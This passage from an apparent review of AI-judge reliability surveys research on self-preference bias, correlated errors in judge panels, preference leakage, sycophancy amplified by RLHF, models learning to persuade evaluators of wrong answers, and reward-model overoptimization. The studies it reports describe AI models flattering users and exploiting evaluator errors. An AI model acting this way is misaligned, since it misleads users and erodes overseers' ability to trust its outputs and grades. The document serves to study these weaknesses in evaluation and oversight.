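More capable judges weren't reliably fairer. The researchers also tested whether each model could pick the better answer when the quality gap was large. Seven models did so less than 80 percent of the time, some of them close to chance, so their self-preference scores mean little. Of the other 13, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8, and three were in between. LongCat was the most accurate, at 87 percent, and had the strongest self-preference. Grok 4 Fast was almost as accurate,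 at 85 percent, but favored itself by only 3.5 points.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. The target rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it adjusts for judges that change their verdicts with the order, but not for a judge's preferences in style. If LongCat writes detailed answers and prefers detailed answers from any model, it will still get a high self-preference score. And if most judges rate Claude's answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini do, Claude will get a negative score just by agreeing with the majority.

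Comparing each judge with other judges on the same outputs deals with the second problem. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can read images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. After adjustment for each judge's leniency, all 12 models scored their own captions above the judges' average, whereas results for written answers are mixed. This comparison still doesn't separate favoritism from taste, since a model may write in a style that it rates higher than other judges do, whoever wrote the caption.

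### Rubrics and checkable criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether a rubric prevents self-preference by having the judge answer narrow questions about one answer at a time. They used 12 judges and criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, they measured how often the judge passed it anyway. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

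On written instructions such as the one about commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts on code were still 97 percent accurate overall. A judge that wrongly passes 20 percent of its own failures but only 1 percent of other models' would have a ratio of 20 and could still be right nearly all the time.

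A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. But GPT-5 may miss a bug that most judges can find. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem the same way when checking that program. It would then miss its own bug but catch different bugs in other models' code, without favoring itself in any ordinary sense.

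For medical conversations, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After an adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high out of 100, which could be enough to change which leading model ranks first. The smallest Gemma model scored itself about 11 points too high. The two Llama judges wrongly credited their own answers less often than they did other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy.

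### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of authorship from that of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, 30 times over, from a list of 200 prewritten sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognize a model's wording. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

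The same ten models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

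Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. In an analysis of all ten judges that allowed the effect to differ between them, the effect typically varied by about half a point, and its average was not significant in either direction.

Next, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and showed them to the judge again, labeled either as its own or as another language model's. Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, and its true source had no detectable effect.

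All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to selections labeled as another model's. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

The labels had a smaller and less uniform effect on research proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points and also raised novelty and excitement scores, but it lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Since its effect varied by criterion, the label may lead judges to apply assumptions about what each kind of author tends to write, rather than simply making them more generous.

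### Familiarity, shared standards and recognition

A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability. If judges prefer text that is predictable to them, they will favor their own answers even without recognizing them. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine judges by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to each judge. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 even among the most predictable outputs, so predictability can't fully explain self-preference.

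A judge may also apply the standards that shaped its own writing. If its training has taught it that a good answer opens with a summary, it will open with a summary and reward other models for doing the same. It may also repeat its own mistakes. For example, a judge that misreads a programming problem when answering it may misread it again when grading. If this explanation is right, a judge can favor its own text without recognizing it, and hiding the author's name won't remove the preference. Judges should also show some favoritism toward similar models, although Garg found only a little of this among judges with the same character.

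The unlabeled story test is some evidence against the idea that models choose and judge by the same standards, because each model made distinctive choices but didn't favor them on average. However, the models chose elements for their usefulness in a story and then scored the selections on other qualities, such as originality, so they may have applied different standards at the two stages.

The third explanation is that judges favor their own work because they recognize it. In the rubric study, the nine judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code they classified as their own and 0.72 for code they classified as not their own. But a judge might classify code as its own because the code looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. The label experiment is better evidence that information about authorship can change a score, though it doesn't show that judges usually identify who wrote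 an unlabeled answer.

Rewriting the answers reduces self-preference but doesn't show what causes it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, and the self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting made the text less familiar, removed clues to its author and may also have removed stylistic features that the judge liked.

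When judges aren't told who wrote an output, much of their remaining preference for their own outputs probably comes from using the same standards and making the same mistakes as when they wrote them, especially on tasks with right answers. Telling judges who wrote the output adds a separate effect, which seems to occur in most of them.

### Keeping authors from grading themselves

Human raters share some of a judge's other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but self-preference has no clear counterpart in an outside rater, because a crowdworker comparing two chatbots' answers wrote neither. A judge that favors its own outputs therefore adds an error that the raters it replaces couldn't make. A person may like writing that resembles their own, but these tastes vary across a pool of raters and partly cancel out, whereas a single judge applies the same taste to every comparison.

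A model judging its own output is most like an author reviewing their own paper, which journals prevent by choosing someone else. Developers can similarly use a judge from an unrelated model family, although unrelated judges can still share errors. They can also remove labels that name the author, which takes almost no effort. Hiding authorship is harder when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation already shows who wrote it.

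Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own outputs. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on code with the majority verdict of five judges, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The panel was still much more likely to pass GPT-5's failed programs than those of unrelated models.

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in four judges that strongly favored their own answers, and they remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9 percent, so the average reduction for the other three must have been somewhere between 10 and 20 percent.

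Having judges reason more is a less dependable remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. With the added control, Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent and that reasoning often increased self-preference in Qwen models. In the rubric study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its default setting was 84 percent accurate on written instructions, with a self-preference ratio of 0.98. High reasoning effort raised its accuracy to 92 percent but also raised the ratio to 1.63.

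## Errors that judges share with one another and with the models they grade

A panel of judges reduces the effect of one member's favoritism because the other members can outvote it, but voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. A panel is therefore less useful when its members are often wrong about the same items.

The usual argument for panels of judges rests on a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter on a question with two possible answers is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. When independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, their majority is still right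 only 70 percent of the time.

Real panels fall between these extremes. The effective number of judges, a measure that researchers have borrowed from survey statistics, shows where:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To find ρ, researchers score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, correlate the scores of every pair of judges across the items, and average the results. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much from item to item as the panel's does. The panel counts as k judges when ρ is 0 and as one judge when ρ is 1. The result can't exceed 1/ρ, so if the average correlation is 0.25, even a huge panel counts as no more than four judges.

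### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item. In its MNLI part, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the label chosen by most of the 100 people as correct.

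On 1,000 MNLI items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel counts as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 judges

A typical set of five of the nine judges counts as 1.96 independent judges, and adding the other four raises that by only 0.22. At this correlation, a panel of any size would count as at most about 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated judges that made mistakes at those rates but independently of one another, to see how well such a panel would perform. The table compares the simulated and real panels on MNLI, on two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers.

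| Dataset | Effective number | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it everywhere else. But a developer couldn't have picked that judge without the correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5 percent accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

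Even unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9 percent of them. They gave the same wrong label to the other 29, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A developer who sends only split decisions to human reviewers would miss all 29 errors.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

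Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' output hardly changed the effective number. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Smarter ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, reliably closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

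### The comparison with people

Kohli reports that people have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three ChaosNLI datasets, and suggests that the shortage of independence is specific to model judges. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the distribution of its 100 human labels. The difference in panel size matters little, since nine people with the same correlations would have an effective number between 3.9 and 5.5.

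The simulation makes people look better in two other ways. It draws the labels for each item independently, so it leaves out habits that a particular group of ten raters might share. It also treats the label most people chose as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error. The figures are therefore good evidence that people's departures from the majority label are more scattered than models', but weak evidence that people share fewer misunderstandings.

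*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares judges' votes with the full spread of human labels rather than with a single correct label. If 60 percent of people choose one label and 40 percent another, one randomly chosen person gives a poor estimate of that split, and several people give a better one. A panel of 32 models estimated the split as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32 matched 1.5 people on online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

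More judges of the same kind would barely help. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number would raise the MNLI figure from 2.3 to 2.4. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges counted as 1.97 to 2.23 judges, about the same as nine judges did.

Choosing panel members for their differences helps a little. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new items.

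### Stronger judges share more of their errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reported a similar shortfall with different judges and data. Its main panel had ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

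That is more than Kohli's nine, but the small models were much less accurate, and random mistakes lower the correlation between judges' errors. On 400 of the pairs, Hossain and colleagues compared the ten with a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges averaged 63 percent accuracy and the three frontier judges 92 percent. But the frontier judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent judges. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Each frontier judge made only about 30 errors, so these estimates are rough.

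The frontier panel was right on 93.3 percent of the pairs. The ten small judges were right on 60.3 percent, with ties counted as wrong. A high effective number is therefore no reason to prefer a panel. It measures how much the judges repeat one another, and bad judges can be wrong in many different ways. Combining all six frontier judges in the study with five small ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but this mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, less than the three frontier judges alone.

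Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. When ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes, which an analyst might wrongly treat as 1,000 separate observations. When Hossain and colleagues counted votes this way in many resampled sets of 100 pairs, they found a significant difference between the preferred and rejected answers in 79 percent of the sets, compared with 52 percent when they counted each pair once. The difference was real, so the extra findings weren't false, but counting every vote separately overstated the evidence for them.

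A different kind of judge may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which grade more cheaply and quickly. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper's possible explanations include overly literal reading, a reluctance to give top grades, and conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric didn't state. If unwritten conventions are the cause, adding them to the rubric would help more than adding another judge.

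### Where panels have worked

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. It compares GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In three tests, judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the researchers used kappa to measure the judges' agreement with human annotators. In a fourth, the judges ranked chatbots, and the researchers used a rank correlation to compare that ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's visitors.

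| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA (kappa) | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA (kappa) | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena (rank correlation) | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a few cheap models could replace an expensive one on these tasks, at a seventh to an eighth of the price. It is weaker evidence that voting helps, because each of the three members beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions by itself. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on that test from 0.627 to 0.725.

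Voting itself brought only a small benefit, measured by comparing the panel with its own members. The panel beat its best member on three of the four tests, by 0.004 to 0.048, and lost on the other. Verga and colleagues report every member separately, although Kohli describes their work as comparing panels with their average member. Using the panel also meant that a developer didn't have to guess which member would be best, which changed from test to test. The panel's errors were also more even across the chatbots it graded. On one set of questions, the gap between its accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

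A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether a product's description supported a claim about it, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Its majority vote still matched the final labels 95.0 percent of the time, and no single judge did better.

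The final labels favored the majority, though. The program that generated the data had already labeled each item, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review whenever the majority of judges agreed with it, which happened on 89 percent of the items. A judge that correctly disagreed would have counted as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of the accepted items and overturned 12 labels. All 21 judges had agreed on 100 of those 400 items, and the expert overturned none of the labels on those 100.

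Unanimity was much more reliable here than in Kohli's test, probably for two reasons. It is usually easier to tell whether a description says "silver" than whether one sentence implies another. The judges' labels on the accepted items also matched those of the generating program, which had labeled them by a different method, and agreement between methods is stronger evidence than agreement among judges that may make the same mistakes.

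### Mistakes shared with the graded model

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. If both treat a false statement as true, the judge will mark it correct. This partly explains self-preference, since a model can misread a problem when answering it and again when grading the answer. Models from different companies can also share mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the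 same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures.

Some overlap in errors is to be expected, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the rest. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, because they would all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

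Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated most models less accurate than the judge, especially those related to it, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose, for example, that the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, including 55 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of these, the judge credits the model with 64 correct answers instead of 60. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would be expected to match on only 5, for a score of 60. A stronger model loses credit on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

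That experiment is a simplified case, because most judges read and assess an answer instead of comparing it with their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges assess free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. They also asked the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

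The similarity score corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but it defines chance agreement as the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two independent models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, they would both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so they would agree on 65.3 percent. Two models with these accuracies that actually agree on 80 percent have a similarity of 0.42. The full version of the score uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

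Each of the nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, where it got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. After an adjustment for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

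The adjustment relies on multiple-choice accuracy, which may differ from accuracy in free-text responses. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

They also compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the high correlation among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges fits the same trend. If it continues, outside judges will become a weaker safeguard just as people find it harder to check the answers themselves.

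### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote. The student model learns its teacher's style as well as its knowledge, so a judge that is the teacher or a related model may reward features the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small Mistral model, the student, was then trained on each teacher's answers, and the same was done with a Qwen model. Each pair of students competed on two benchmarks, with their teachers as judges. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 62 percent of comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 38 percent. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 24 percent above it. The preference leakage score is the average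 of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score involves Gemini, so the evidence that the problem is widespread is weaker than the paper suggests. But there could still be leakage when the score is near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama rate similar writing highly, each may favor the other's student as much as its own.

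The researchers varied the relationship between the teacher and the judge for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for developers, because the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of training almost intact. Mixing in answers from people or other models reduced the score in proportion, but the researchers found no safe threshold. The score was only 5.2 percent when the student trained on the teacher's preferences between answers, as in AI feedback, instead of on the teacher's own answers.

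The judges identified their own students' answers about as often as they would by guessing at random, so they don't seem to favor their students by recognizing them. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8 percent.

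These scores compare judges with each other, so they can't show which judge agrees more with people. To test that, Li, Sun and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna, trained on data from GPT models. GPT-4 went against the human label in favor of that model's answer more often than in favor of the other answer, by 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help, but adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

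Using an unrelated judge would be simpler, but an evaluator would have to know which models' answers the graded model was trained on, and most developers don't publish that.

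## How errors add up when a model is trained on simulated judgments

Errors can enter at each step between the quality developers want and a policy trained on AI feedback. A human verdict approximates quality, a model judge approximates the human verdict, a reward model approximates the judge, and the policy learns to score well on the reward model.

Suppose people pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time, and a judge agrees with them 80 percent of the time. On 100 pairs, people are right on 80 and wrong on 20. If the judge disagrees with people at the same rate in both groups, it agrees with them on 64 of the 80 and disagrees on 4 of the 20. When people pick the worse answer, disagreeing with them means picking the better one, so the judge is right on 68 pairs.

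That figure depends on the errors being independent. The judge is right on all 100 pairs if the 20 disagreements all fall on pairs that people got wrong, but on only 60 if they all fall on pairs that people got right. An 80 percent agreement rate is therefore consistent with any accuracy from 60 to 100 percent.

If errors are independent, each further step of this kind shrinks the advantage over guessing by the same factor. People are 30 percentage points above chance, the judge is 18, and a reward model that matches the judge 80 percent of the time is about 11. In practice a reward model can do better, because independent errors partly average out. But the policy can learn to exploit errors that have a pattern.

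### Raters who reward agreement

One such pattern is sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

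To see whether human raters encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But the crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

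However, users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model judge to assess the user's claim as well as the answers. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

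The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So some groups of raters reward flattery in some situations, but human raters don't generally prefer it.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for a policy that perfectly maximizes reward minus the drift penalty. If all answers that agree with a user's mistake earn the same reward, and all corrections earn the same lower reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

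e^(reward gap / τ)

where τ is the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the mistake 30 percent of the time, the trained policy agrees 41 percent of the time when τ is 1, and 98 percent of the time when τ is 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each factual question on which a user pushed a wrong answer or challenged the model, they generated 64 answers that gave in and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the answers that gave in had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more answers, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored giving in and decreased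 on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that raters are most biased when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the misconception in it. If they are right, a model judge has an advantage, since it usually judges prompts it didn't write. But it may have learned to predict what the people who wrote them would like, and its instructions can also bias it.

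Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a judge's instructions affect training. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce one, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

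### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy might also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three minutes per question to judge answers from before and after training. The share of answers they accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that both versions got wrong, people accepted 46.7 percent of the answers from before training and 70.2 percent of those from after.

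Later work casts doubt on the explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, at least 86 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story. When they supplied full stories to both models, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

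Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three original setups and didn't repeat the human study. Still, the original result is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is stronger evidence about evaluators that can't check an answer, because they can reward only how convincing it sounds. A model judge that grades a summary without seeing the document can't check it either.

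### How selection magnifies error

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change, so this shows the effect of selection alone.

Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.7. The highest score among 16 answers will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score. The quality of that answer will average 0.7 times that, or 1.24 standard deviations above mean quality.

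The highest-scoring answer's score is 2.52 standard deviations of quality above average, of which 1.24 is quality and 1.29 is error (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). The errors average zero across all answers, but the highest score usually goes to an answer that is good and also has an error in its favor, so a judge with no bias on ordinary answers still overrates the answers it selects. Asking the same judge again won't help if it makes the same error each time.

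Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When error and quality are independent and normal,

expected quality gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With a correlation of 0.7, about half (0.49) of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. Because this fraction is constant, choosing from more answers always improves quality in this model. The top-scoring answer out of 1,000 would be 2.27 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.24 for the top-scoring answer out of 16.

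### Curves that rise and fall

Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

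The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N sampling, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

gold score gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. When d reaches 5, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d × (α − β × log d).

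Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A drift penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The experiment scored answers with a gold model instead of people, so it couldn't show how people would have rated them. But AlpacaFarm later found overoptimization with crowdworkers' labels too.

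Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study what Gao and colleagues had left unclear, the effect of the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This quantity grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises it by only 40 percent. (A plain logarithm fitted some of the data about as well, and it also grows slowly.)

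Their theory suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many labels would justify raising it by only about 2.3. Cheap AI labels therefore make it safe to optimize somewhat harder, but the safe limit grows much more slowly than the number of labels. In these experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the standard of quality, so the result doesn't cover errors in the labeler.

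### When large errors are common

Quality shouldn't fall under the model with normal errors, so when it does, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. For example, very large errors may be more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

An exceptional score can come from a very good answer with a moderate error, or from an ordinary answer with a huge error. If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that the first explanation is far more likely. If the error distribution has a heavy tail, huge errors are common enough that the second explanation becomes more likely as scores get more extreme, and the top score gives almost no information about quality.

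*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares three cases in which quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, quality keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, which are large more often than normal errors, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer. In one simulation, quality was still rising at 512 answers even though it must eventually fall, so a test with 512 answers can't prove that 5,000 would be safe.

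*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed reward errors also weaken the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that writes this answer one time in a thousand gains about 10 points of average reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.006. The penalty barely increases, and 999 out of 1,000 answers are no better than before.

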